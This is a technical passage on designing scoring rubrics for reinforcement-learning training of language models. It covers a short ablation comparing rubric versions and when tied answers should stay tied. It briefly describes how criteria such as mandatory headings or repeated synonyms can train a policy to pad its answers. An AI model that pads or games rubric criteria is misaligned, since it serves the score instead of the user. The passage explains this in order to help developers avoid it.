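The most direct check is to train briefly with both rubrics from the same checkpoint. Tian and colleagues did this for 20 steps with the original and revised versions of a rubric shared by all requests for one kind of video, keeping the data order and random state the same. On the fixed measures, the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after 20, averaged over the three kinds of video. The difference is small, but the design rules out most other explanations for it, and 20 steps take far less compute than a second full run.

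### When a tie is correct

Some answers tie because they are equally good. Suppose eight answers to "What is the chance of rolling an even number on a die?" all say one half and explain why in a sentence. The developer could give them different scores by adding criteria for headings or a worked formula, but these wouldn't help the user.

Real rubrics contain criteria of this kind. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a rubric for a similar question about a die, where the answer is also one half. That rubric requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings and the calculation in a particular mathematical format. Another rubric, for a question about the age at which children commonly get an elbow injury, requires the answer to use two synonyms for the injury at least twice each. These criteria could produce plenty of variance while training the policy to pad its answers.

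A tie is probably correct if independent judges see no difference between the answers, disagree about which is better, or change their preferences when the answers are reordered. It is also correct if the answers take different but equally valid approaches, such as two good plots for the same story. Before accepting the tie, the developer should confirm with a stronger judge that the answers meet the criteria, since they can all share the same mistake.

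If they do, the developer should leave the criteria unchanged and let the group contribute nothing to the update. The saturated criteria can stay in the rubric in case later answers fail them.
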